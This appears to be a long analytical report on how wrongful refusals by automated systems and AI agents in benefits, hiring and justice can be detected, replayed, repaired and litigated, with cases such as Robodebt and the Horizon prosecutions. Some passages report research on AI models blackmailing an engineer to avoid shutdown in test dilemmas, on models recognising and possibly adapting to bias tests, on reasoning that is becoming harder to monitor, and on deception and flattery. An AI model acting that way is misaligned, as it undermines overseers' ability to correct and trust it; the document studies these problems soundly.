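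The minister, Sam Rae, told parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" and relies on what assessors record first (HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026)). That is true of what goes into the tool, but his critics were asking who controls the result. An assessor who ticks the wrong box for mobility can fix her own mistake, but if she records everything correctly and a woman who can't wash herself still gets too little help, the fault is in the rules, which the assessor can't change.

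The department still blamed assessors for wrong results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Assessors could take the blame for a classification they had no power to change.

### How blame moves to junior staff

Green thinks oversight policies let agency leaders, like the vendors Narayanan describes, blame a human reviewer when an algorithm fails. In the clearest example, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and disciplined them. The officers had certainly investigated badly, but the chief had chosen to use the system, and he admitted that it was wrong 96 percent of the time.

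A reviewer may have formal authority to disagree with a recommendation and still find it unwise. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a program that advises caseworkers but officially leaves the final decision to them. One participant pointed out that the program's public description couldn't show the conditions they worked under. A caseworker might be short of time and might have to justify any disagreement in a report that quality staff would check, while agreeing would take one click. The study didn't measure whether caseworkers behaved as this participant feared, but VA staff face similar incentives. A lawyer for veterans told NOTUS that some overburdened employees have a reason to think, "AI said it's good, I'll just click approve."

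Shifting the blame to a human reviewer can also leave more of the burden of error on the people affected. An agency that treats a wrongful refusal as one reviewer's mistake can discipline her and correct that case without reopening similar ones.

### What makes review more effective

Some changes help reviewers. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises evidence that people rely less on bad advice when they have to decide before seeing the computer's recommendation. Explanations also reduce over-reliance if checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. A caseworker can quickly check a sum against two payslips, but not a statement that 600 pages contain no evidence of a back injury.

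Reviewers therefore need the original file, not just the software's summary. They also need information the software may not have had. The judges who outperformed their algorithm probably used such information, and a caseworker can often get it by phoning the claimant. One call to the roofer would have revealed that his surgeon had changed the advice. Calls take time, so an agency that counts only completed cases discourages the reviews most likely to find its mistakes.

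Some regulators treat frequent disagreement with an algorithm as a sign of meaningful review. Green objects that if officials often need to override an algorithm, the agency should improve it or stop using it. A low override rate is also ambiguous, since reviewers may agree because the software is usually right or because they have stopped checking. An agency can find out which by putting files with known errors into reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch. If they miss 70 of 100 wrongful refusals, the agency should not treat their approval as a safeguard.

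Green would require agencies to produce evidence of this kind before they use an algorithm for important decisions. They would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the task and show that the proposed human review works, and the public would have to review and approve their case.

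## Whether AI agents are as correctable as scoring formulas

Most of the evidence that algorithms are easy to correct comes from studies of scoring formulas, which give the same answer to the same inputs every time. An AI agent like the one that refused the roofer chooses which pages to open, reads free text, looks things up and writes its own reasons. Each of these steps could make its mistakes harder to find, reproduce or repair than a formula's, though perhaps still easier than an official's.

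### Testing an agent with paired files

Testers can still give an agent two files that differ in one fact. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models pairs of invented applicants for real American jobs. The applicants in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, put White applicants forward 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly above the 1.6-point gap a field experiment found among human employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White applicants, and most favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points.

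GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to the two applicants in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White one in 953 and the Black one in 443. If a formula had done this, the name would have caused every difference. But a language model can answer the same question differently on a second try, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Gao and colleagues used the setting meant to prevent this, called *temperature zero*, at which the model always picks the most likely next word. However, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, warn that "Temperature 0 is not determinism". Chance can't explain why White applicants were favoured more than twice as often. But to learn whether one applicant lost because of her name, a tester would have to run both versions of her file many times.

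Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models to judge job applications, loan files and emergency patients, again changing only the name. None of their 36 comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. Candidates listed first ranked slightly higher, and this effect was at least as large as that of race. A benefit agent might similarly give more weight to whichever letter comes first in a file, and a test that changes only names would miss that.

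Mullainathan thought a personnel manager would behave better if she knew someone was testing her, and language models may do the same. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four different names and asked what the request was for, 89 percent of the answers called it a fairness or bias test. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), an audit of how models distribute charitable aid, suggests that models answer more carefully when a test is this obvious than when a request is ordinary. Vohra and Ravikiran couldn't confirm this. Their models gave equal rankings to applications that differed only in race and to those that differed only in a hobby, but equal rankings are correct in both cases, so they don't show whether recognizing the test changed the answers.

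An agency should therefore disguise its tests and vary them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study with 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the models' answers. An agent that treats two names alike, for example, might still treat two dialects differently.

Testers also need borderline files. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested 11 models on 15 pairs of emergency scenarios that differed in religious appearance, gender or race. The change made almost no difference in six pairs, all involving violence in progress, and all the larger differences came from the other nine. A disability agency would probably learn more from files like the roofer's, with its two conflicting letters, than from files with one clear diagnosis.

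Paired tests can also measure how much weight a model gives to each fact. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) compared how people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged would-be immigrants. When someone tried to speak English but couldn't, the models' penalty was more than four times as large as people's. The models also gave more weight to education, so they may have applied common preferences more rigidly than people do. Both models are now obsolete, but an immigration office could run the same test on a current model before using it.

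A tester can find wrongful refusals that affect every group alike by writing cases with known answers, as Posner and Saran (2026) did in *Silicon Formalism*. They reused an experiment in which 61 American federal judges decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. The injured woman would get $750,000 for pain and suffering under Nebraska law but $250,000 under Kansas law, which caps such awards. The experimenters varied where the accident happened, which legal test applied and which party seemed more sympathetic, making eight versions of the case. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time.

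Posner and Saran don't treat every departure from the expected answer as a mistake. One of the legal tests left some discretion, and the judges applied the cap less often than the law seemed to require, perhaps because they thought it unjust to a badly injured woman. But the experiment shows that a model is much easier to test than judges are. The researchers could run every version of the case 25 times, whereas only about eight judges decided each one. A benefit agency could test a model repeatedly on invented claims in the same way, as long as experienced officials agreed on the right answers first.

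### What an agency must keep to replay a decision

To replay a formula's decision, an agency needs the formula and one row of data. To replay an agent's decision, it needs to have kept:

- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the instructions in force that day, including any that the supplier added
- the documents as the agent received them, because it may have read a faulty transcription of a scanned page
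- the result of every search and database lookup
- the steps the agent took and the answer it gave.

When an agency replays a claim to check an agent's decision, it is easy to forget that the data the agent looked up may have changed. Suppose an agent refuses a claim in March because a wage database wrongly shows that the claimant is working, and her employer corrects the entry in June. If the agency replays the claim in July using the current database, the agent will award the claim. The agency may conclude that someone has already repaired the agent, even though the agent would still trust any wrong entry it found.

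The provider may also retire the model. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing a set of simple test questions in the summer of 2026. Before they could run the finished test, Google had retired the model and redirected requests to its successor, so they left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their results. An agency that replayed an old claim after such a change would still get an answer, but it would come from the successor rather than the model used to decide the claim.

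The new model's answer could help one claimant by giving the agency a reason to review his file, but it couldn't show why the old model refused him or who else the old model refused for the same reason. An agency can reduce the risk of losing access to an old model by choosing an *open-weight* model, whose files it can download and keep. Otherwise it has to rely on the vendor to preserve the old version.

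Good records are useful even after the model is no longer available. If the roofer's agency had recorded each step, it could search for every claim in which the agent skipped a letter as a duplicate, and reopen those claims without rerunning the agent. Officials rarely leave such a record. The official who mistook the September letter for a copy of the March one probably made no note of it, and she may not remember the file.

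Even with everything stored, a replay can produce a different result. Posner and Saran couldn't choose GPT-5's temperature, because OpenAI doesn't let users change this setting, which controls how random the output is. Suppose an agent would refuse a certain file three times in ten. A single replay would probably produce an award, and the agency might dismiss the original refusal as a one-off. If a tester ran the file 100 times, she would get about 30 refusals and know that the problem was real. The claimant could also use that result to show that the same software would usually have paid him, whereas nobody can measure how often an official would have decided the same file differently.

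### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues tested how consistently models answer correctly. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, with each group testing the same skill with small changes. A model passes a group only if it answers all four questions correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five best of the 18 models got 96 to 98 percent of the questions right on a single try, but passed only 86 percent of the groups on average.

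| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scores less than 7 points below GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but more than 29 points below it on repeated tries. An agency that chose a model by its single-try score might think Claude Opus 5.5 only slightly worse. Small, fast models do especially badly, and an agency with millions of claims to process may be tempted to use one.

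These results probably understate how well the models would do on most benefit claims. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, and 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. On text-only questions, the nine best models passed between 83 and 97 percent of the groups. But benefit files contain scans and handwriting, and reading text in images was among the models' weaker skills.

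The human volunteers answered 90.8 percent of their questions correctly, a lower score than the best models achieved. Each volunteer answered a question only once, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86 percent. But officials do differ from one another, as the gap between lenient and strict judges in New York showed. On legal questions, models seem to have become much more consistent. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study in which some older models gave unstable answers to as many as half of the legal disputes. For each version of the accident case, GPT-5 gave the same answer in all 25 runs.

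Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model got wrong on all six attempts. A tester can reproduce these errors as easily as a formula's. The other half came from questions the model sometimes got right. Those errors are more like an official's slips, and a test that runs each file once may easily miss them.

Kelly and colleagues also found that a model's failure on one question was a poor guide to its performance on similar ones. When one of the 12 best models failed a group of four similar questions, it usually had trouble with only one and got the other three right every time. This is a disadvantage compared with a formula. If a formula miscounts part-time earnings, it does so for everybody who has them, and the agency knows whose cases to reopen. But an agent might misread one surgeon's letter and correctly read three others that say nearly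 the same thing. The agency would then have to recheck far more files to find the people it had wronged.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

With a formula, an auditor can calculate how much each fact changed the result. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a rejected job applicant who scored 28.1. When the researchers neutralised the facts that stood in for sex, age and race, her score rose to 66.3, enough to go through. They also calculated how many points she had lost because of each fact. The largest loss, 9.83 points, came from information indicating that she was a woman.

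An agent gives its reasons in words, which are easier to read than a scoring formula but harder to trust. As *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, points out, a language model's explanation may not reflect what drove its answer. A model's written working can also be misleading. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which models, mostly small ones, made mistakes while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right answer step by step and then gave a different one.

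One way to check the reason a model gives for a decision is to remove that reason and see whether the decision changes. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) did this with models that matched patients to clinical trials. When a model judged a patient ineligible, the researchers rewrote the medical record so that the stated obstacle no longer applied, and asked again. GPT-5 changed its decision in 358 of 602 valid rewrites, or 59.5 percent, and the older GPT-4.1 in 65 percent. After clinicians checked a small sample of the rewrites, the researchers raised these estimates to about 67 and 73 percent.

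That still leaves many patients whom the model would turn away after they had dealt with the reason it gave. Some may have been ineligible for a second reason it hadn't mentioned, so its explanation could have been true but incomplete. Whether the reasons in a refusal letter are false or only incomplete, the roofer might pay his surgeon for a report that answers every point, send it in, and be refused again.

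Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is working on methods that examine a model's internal activity directly. An agency could use them only with access to the model's internals, which vendors of closed models usually don't share.

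Officials don't always know their own reasons either, and nobody can rerun an official's decision with a fact removed. A tester can rerun an agent this way and look for the cause without relying on the agent's own explanation. Changing the reference number on the September letter would expose the fault, even though the refusal the roofer received never mentioned duplicates. But the roofer sees only the refusal, so he has to start from the reasons the agent wrote.

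### Changing the instructions or retraining the model

The roofer's agency repaired its agent in an afternoon because the fault was in the instructions. Engineers can rewrite an instruction as quickly as they can change a formula, but they can't predict the result as exactly. If they tell the agent to read every letter in full, it may start giving weight to old letters it used to ignore, and refuse people it used to pay. Before installing the change, they should run the revised agent on a large set of old claims and review every decision that changes.

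Instructions can't always change how a model judges. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war-crimes case that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to professional judges and law students. The students had paid more attention to precedent, while the judges had been more likely to rule for a sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o decided like the students. Posner and Saran tried to make it decide like a judge by changing its instructions, but failed. An agency that wanted its agent to show some of the mercy Michigan's staff had shown might have the same difficulty.

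If the fault lies in the model, someone has to retrain it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how well such retraining works on Anthropic's Claude models. They were trying to stop serious misconduct in invented dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Misreading a hospital letter is a very different fault, but any retrained model raises the same question of whether it behaves better only in cases like the ones it trained on.

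Kutasov and colleagues first trained the AI on about 10,000 examples of it behaving well in situations closely resembling the test. This reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

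Training worked better with a different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These examples resembled the test much less, yet they improved the results as much as direct training did, with 28 times less text. The model also did better in a separate assessment. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better can be more effective than only showing it what to do, and that doing both seems to work best.

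Good officials learn in a similar way. An official who understands why a recent letter matters more than an old one can apply that understanding to files unlike any in her training. A benefit agency risks making too narrow a repair. Suppose it had trained the roofer's agent on thousands of files in which two letters shared a reference number. The agent might pass every test with matching numbers and still discard a letter because it had the same date as another. Anyone who checked the repair only with the test that had found the fault would think the repair had worked.

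Researchers disagree about how often repairs carry over to new situations. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, are more hopeful. They had AI agents look for fixes for ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a test that the agents hadn't used, in long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These fixes also beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours each.

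The two findings are compatible, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests already measured well, and had their agents improve several measures at once. A benefit agency cannot expect to find a ready-made test for wrongful refusals under its own rules. It would have to build one from cases that experienced officials had decided carefully, and set some of those cases aside to check the repair.

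Repairs can also go too far. In the hiring audit, OpenAI's models favoured White applicants by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black applicants by 0.61 points in 2024, then showed no measurable gap in 2026. Gao and colleagues think changes in training probably explain this, though the models also differed in other ways. An employer that had used each model in turn would have changed how it treated applicants each time, perhaps without anyone there deciding to.

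### One model in many institutions

Officials in different offices make different mistakes, which gives people some protection against being wrongly refused by all of them. Suppose 100,000 people each need a decision from a disability agency, a health insurer and a housing office, and each institution wrongly refuses 5 percent of them. That makes 15,000 wrongful refusals. If the three institutions make their mistakes independently, about 14,260 people are wrongly refused at least once, and only 12 or 13 are wrongly refused by all three. If all three use the same model and it fails on the same people, the 15,000 refusals fall on 5,000 people, each of whom loses an income, a treatment and a home and has three appeals to prepare.

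The real figure would lie somewhere in between, because institutions ask different questions and give their agents different instructions. The rule about duplicate letters applied only at the roofer's agency, so it would not have harmed him at the housing office. But a weakness in the model itself, such as trouble with handwriting, could harm him at every institution that used the model.

Using different models may not help much. On one of Kelly and colleagues' spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three versions produced 11 wrong answers in total. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on psychological experiments, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do well and badly on the same experiments. It concludes that switching model families alone is unlikely to close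 the gap with people. Neither study looked at real refusals, so they can't show how often two institutions would wrong the same person.

People share errors too. One of Kelly and colleagues' trick questions asked about an event that never happened, and three of the four volunteers who answered it named a real treaty. The federal judges in the accident case also tended to err in the same direction, by avoiding the cap. But people and models did badly on different tasks. The volunteers did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and were good at counting objects, which the models often got wrong. A person who reads the file herself may therefore catch more of a model's mistakes than a second model would, as long as she doesn't simply defer to the first model.

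A shared model has a clear advantage for system correction because a single repair can reach every institution that uses it. If the model is closed, though, only the vendor can make that repair. An agency that found its agent misreading handwritten letters could change the instructions, have staff type the letters out, or send those files to officials. It couldn't retrain the model, and the vendor might have more pressing faults to fix for larger customers. An agency can correct its own officials, or a formula it owns, without relying on a vendor.

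Even a quick repair by the vendor would not reverse earlier refusals. The vendor may know what went wrong but not whose claims it affected, and the agency, which has the claimants' files, may never learn there was a fault. If the vendor includes the repair in a routine update, the agency may notice only that its agent is approving more handwritten claims. Unless somebody tells the agency why, it has no particular reason to reopen the claims it has already refused.

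## Who must prove the error and who pays for it in law

When an agency doesn't reopen a wrongful refusal on its own initiative, the claimant has to persuade a tribunal or court to correct it. Legal rules then determine who loses if the facts stay unclear, what the agency must disclose, and whether anyone pays for the harm.

### Burdens and standards of proof

The *standard of proof* is how sure a court must be before it can rule for the side with the burden of proof, so it also affects how often that side loses.

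The US Supreme Court explained in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. In most disputes over money, a court must find only that a claim is more likely true than not, so each side bears about the same risk of losing wrongly. In a criminal trial, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so it bears nearly all of that risk. Texas wanted to confine Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely. The Court required a standard between those two because wrongly confining him would do more harm than wrongly releasing him.

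Suppose an agency accuses 100 people of benefit fraud. It has strong evidence against 40, of whom 36 are guilty, and weaker evidence against the other 60, of whom 36 are guilty. A court that only has to find guilt more likely than not might rule against all 100, including 28 innocent people. Under a standard that only the strong cases meet, it would rule against 4 innocent people and clear 36 guilty ones. The stricter standard produces more mistakes, 40 instead of 28, but far fewer of them fall on innocent people.

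### One refusal under *Mathews v. Eldridge*

American courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which Citron criticised, to decide how much checking the government must do before it takes something from someone. The Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefit after reviewing his file, and he argued that it should have given him a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed what he stood to lose, how far a hearing would reduce the risk of a mistake, and the government's interest, including the cost.

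Eldridge lost. The Court noted that disability benefits, unlike welfare, didn't depend on financial need, and that he would receive back payments if he won later. It also thought that these decisions were usually based on routine medical reports, which officials could assess on paper.

The roofer was applying for a benefit, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether applicants have the same protection as people already receiving one. If they do, the first factor favours him because he went fourteen months without an income. The second does too, because the AI agent skipped a medical report that the Court would have expected an official to read.

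The third factor depends on which safeguard the claimant asks for. Suppose the agency refuses 10,000 claims a year. A hearing before each refusal would cost $1,000, or $10 million in all, and would save 300 people from losing $15,000 each, a total of $4.5 million. A court would probably not order the hearings. The agency could instead add to each refusal letter a list of the documents it read and those it skipped. If that cost $2 a letter and helped only 50 people, the agency would spend $20,000 to prevent losses of $750,000.

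An agent that records its steps can produce such a list automatically, while an official would have to write one by hand. Automation can therefore make a safeguard cheap enough for a court to require. But the test works less well for people with unusual files, because the Court said procedures should suit the general run of cases rather than rare exceptions. An agent that fails mainly on claims with two letters from the same hospital could have a low overall error rate, so a court might conclude that the list was unnecessary.

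### How the burden moves without a change in the law

Robodebt's managers left people to disprove debts that the department should have had to prove, even though the law had not changed. The burden of proof can shift in a similar way when an agency checks its own records and doesn't keep the results. *Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State*, by Tomlinson, Sheridan and Harkens, describes how this worked in the EU Settlement Scheme, through which EU citizens applied to stay in Britain after Brexit.

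The Home Office sent each applicant's name, date of birth and national insurance number to the tax and benefits departments. Software looked for matching records, and a Home Office program used them to work out how long the person had lived in the country. The applicant then got a pass, a partial pass or a fail. Anyone who didn't pass had to send more evidence to a caseworker. However, the Home Office didn't retain the automated checks or tell applicants what the software had found.

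People whose records the scheme couldn't match had to prove their residence without knowing what the government already accepted. A cleaner whose employer had recorded her under her maiden name for two years, for example, might spend weeks finding payslips for the wrong years. The scheme did save work for people whose records matched, as they didn't have to collect any payslips.

Software can also determine who has to prove anything. Zußner (2026), in *A Biased Fraud Detection Algorithm*, applies Austrian law to an invented case, and lawyers from other countries apply their own laws to it. In the case, a government's fraud software flags a Mr Capone, who then can't prove that he was unemployed when he received unemployment benefit. He suspects that the software flags foreigners more often than citizens.

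Cristina Fraenkel-Haeberle and Charlotte Langer, writing about Germany, conclude that the recipient would have to repay the benefit. He must prove that he was entitled to it, although a prosecutor would have to prove any charge of fraud. Someone with equally poor records would keep the benefit if nobody checked them. The court would still give no weight to the recipient's complaint about the software, because unequal checks don't entitle him to money he can't show he was owed.

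### The Horizon prosecutions

In Britain, a legal presumption about computers helped the Post Office convict hundreds of innocent people. Sub-postmasters run local post offices, and from 1999 they had to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed more money than a branch held, the Post Office demanded the difference and often prosecuted the sub-postmaster. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015.

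Before 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the Law Commission recommended repealing this rule in 1997. The Post Office had supported the change.

Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it worked. The Post Office still had to prove theft or false accounting beyond reasonable doubt, but its evidence that money was missing came from Horizon, and it didn't have to prove that Horizon was reliable until a sub-postmaster found some reason to doubt it.

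Most sub-postmasters couldn't prove that Horizon was at fault. A sub-postmaster with a £6,000 shortfall could say that she hadn't taken the money, but she couldn't show which transaction Horizon had recorded twice. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known faults. According to Computer Weekly, the barrister Paul Marshall explained that defendants had to tell a jury what was wrong with Horizon when they could only point to the shortfalls. In *Computer says guilty* (2023), the legal commentator David Allen Green writes that a presumption causes miscarriages of justice if people can't realistically rebut it.

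The presumption wasn't the only cause. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose serious problems with Horizon. Even without the presumption, a prosecutor willing to hide those problems might have assured a court that the system worked, but the defence could at least have questioned whoever gave that assurance.

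### Whether England will drop the presumption

The government sought evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. It suggested that any reform cover only evidence that software generates, such as accounts or automated fraud findings, and exclude text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

In February 2026 Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, proposed making prosecutors show that computer evidence was reliable, as they had before 2000. Her revised amendment, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have abolished the presumption that such evidence is reliable. Courts could still have accepted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but otherwise they would have had to be reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. The minister said she preferred to change the rules of criminal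 procedure, and Chakrabarti then withdrew the amendment on 10 March.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) records that the committee approved draft rules on some computer evidence, but only so that ministers could consult the peers who had spoken in the debate. The committee's next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, took effect on 5 October and did not change the rules on such evidence, so the presumption remained in place after both attempts at reform.

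American rule-makers are also moving slowly. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommends no action for now on a proposed federal rule for machine-generated evidence, which it has revised and plans to study further. Utah, however, has adopted its own rule, in force since March (Utah Courts, *Rules of Evidence*, 2026).

None of this would directly help the roofer, because a benefit appeal isn't a criminal trial. The English presumption also applies in civil courts, and Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, asked the minister to change the civil rules too.

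### What people can obtain in the EU, Britain and China

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows a machine to make an important decision alone only if the person explicitly consents, a law authorises it, or a contract makes it necessary. The EU Court of Justice has widened this protection in two cases about credit scores.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency, SCHUFA, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. So a government agency that buys fraud scores from a company can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the results. But a claimant may have to show how heavily the employee relied on the score, and the government agency holds that evidence.

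In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data. Sending her a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, though telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

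That ruling could have helped the roofer learn that his agency had ignored the September letter. But he would still have to prove he qualified for the benefit. To get compensation under the data protection rules, he would also have to show that a breach had harmed him.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including many used for public benefits, even if an employee makes the final decision. The affected person can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act set this right to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that define and govern these high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. The proposal did not change Article 86's date, so the right could take effect before the rules it relies on.

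Article 86 might not help Mr Capone anyway. Leonardo Parona, who discusses the invented case under EU law, thinks the fraud software falls outside the high-risk category, because the Act excludes fraud detection and some systems that only prepare a human decision. National law may help a little more. Zußner suggests that an Austrian campaign group could ask how many foreigners and citizens the software had flagged. In France, officials must normally explain an algorithm's rules on request, but they can refuse if disclosure would make fraud harder to prevent.

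Britain loosened its version of Article 22 with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets institutions make most important decisions by software alone, as long as they tell the person and let her respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health records, which would include many disability claims. A claimant can therefore have a person review her case, but she still has to convince that person, or a tribunal, that the decision was wrong.

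Chinese law is more favourable to claimants on the burden of proof. Xixin Wang, who covers China, writes that the agency must defend its decision in court. If Mr Capone sued, the government would have to show that its software didn't discriminate unfairly against foreigners, which would mean disclosing the factors the software used. If it failed, the court could cancel the decision. To get compensation as well, Mr Capone would have to prove his losses.

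He would have to sue alone, however. Chinese law doesn't allow class actions against agencies, and campaign groups can't bring public-interest cases against them, so thousands of people wronged by the same fault would each need to sue. Wang's answer describes how the law should apply to a hypothetical dispute, so it doesn't show how often Chinese claimants win.

### Who pays for the harm

People who win an appeal usually receive the payments they missed, but they may get nothing for the debt, illness or eviction that followed the refusal. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), the US government had wrongly stopped some people's disability benefits. They received the missed payments, then sued officials over the hardship they had suffered while the benefits were stopped. The Supreme Court wouldn't allow the claim, because Congress had set up a detailed system of appeals that didn't include such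 damages.

*State immunity*, the rule that people can't sue a government without its consent, can even block the payment of arrears. In *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), Illinois had taken too long to process benefit claims from elderly, blind and disabled people. The Supreme Court held that a federal court could order state officials to meet the deadlines in future (a system correction), but couldn't order the state to pay what it had already wrongly withheld (case corrections). People can sometimes avoid this limit by suing in a state's own courts, as the people accused by MiDAS did in Michigan.

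Suing the software company is no easier. The claimant has no contract with the company, and the company's contract with the agency may limit what even the agency can recover. Indiana cancelled a large contract with IBM to automate its welfare system and, after a decade of litigation, won a net award of about $78 million. The award covered the state's losses, not those of people left without benefits.

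A new EU directive on defective products covers software released after 9 December 2026 and makes it easier to prove a defect in a complex product. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who has only lost income will usually get nothing from it.

Group lawsuits let claimants share the cost of lawyers and experts, but that cost can still take most of the settlement. In 2019 the Post Office settled with 555 sub-postmasters for £57.75 million. Their legal and funding costs took about £46 million, which left around £20,000 each for people who had lost businesses and homes and, in some cases, gone to prison. The government later set up more generous schemes, and by June 2025 it had paid out more than £1 billion.

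Taxpayers bore that cost because the government owns the Post Office. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned with the sub-postmasters, told the Lords that the Post Office had also spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position, according to Parallel Parliament. A Fujitsu executive told MPs in January 2024 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute, which sub-postmasters can't enforce in court.

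Some cases are still unresolved. By March 2026, the first appeal over Capture, the accounting software that some branches used before Horizon, had reached the Court of Appeal. The convicted woman had died, and Beamish complained that the Post Office was opposing the appeal while her elderly widower waited. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the benefits department had also prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters. Its review was still behind schedule in July.

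### The case for moving the burden to the institution

The best reason to make institutions prove that their systems work is that they hold the records and can rerun a case, while claimants can do neither. At present, an agency may benefit from keeping poor records, since nobody can use them against it. If it lost any case in which it couldn't explain its decision, it would have a reason to keep good records.

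Sales (2024), a judge on the UK Supreme Court, suggests in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* that if a public body can't explain how its automated system works, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and order an official to make it again. The official could also refuse the benefit, but the claimant would get a new decision without first having to find the fault in the software.

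Probable Futures' *Submission in response to call for evidence* would go further in criminal cases by making prosecutors and software developers prove that a system is reliable. Neither proposal requires an agency to disprove every claim for money. A claimant usually knows more than the agency about when he stopped work or how long he can sit. A court could therefore require him to prove those facts and the agency to prove how its software treated them.

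Moving the burden of proof on the claim itself to the agency would be much more expensive. Suppose 10,000 claims for $12,000 a year rest on evenly balanced evidence, and half of the claimants qualify. If claimants bear the burden, the agency wrongly refuses 5,000 people. If the agency bears the burden, it wrongly pays the other 5,000, at a cost of $60 million a year. Dishonest people would also have a reason to make claims that nobody can check. The number of mistakes is the same either way unless the new rule makes the agency gather better evidence.

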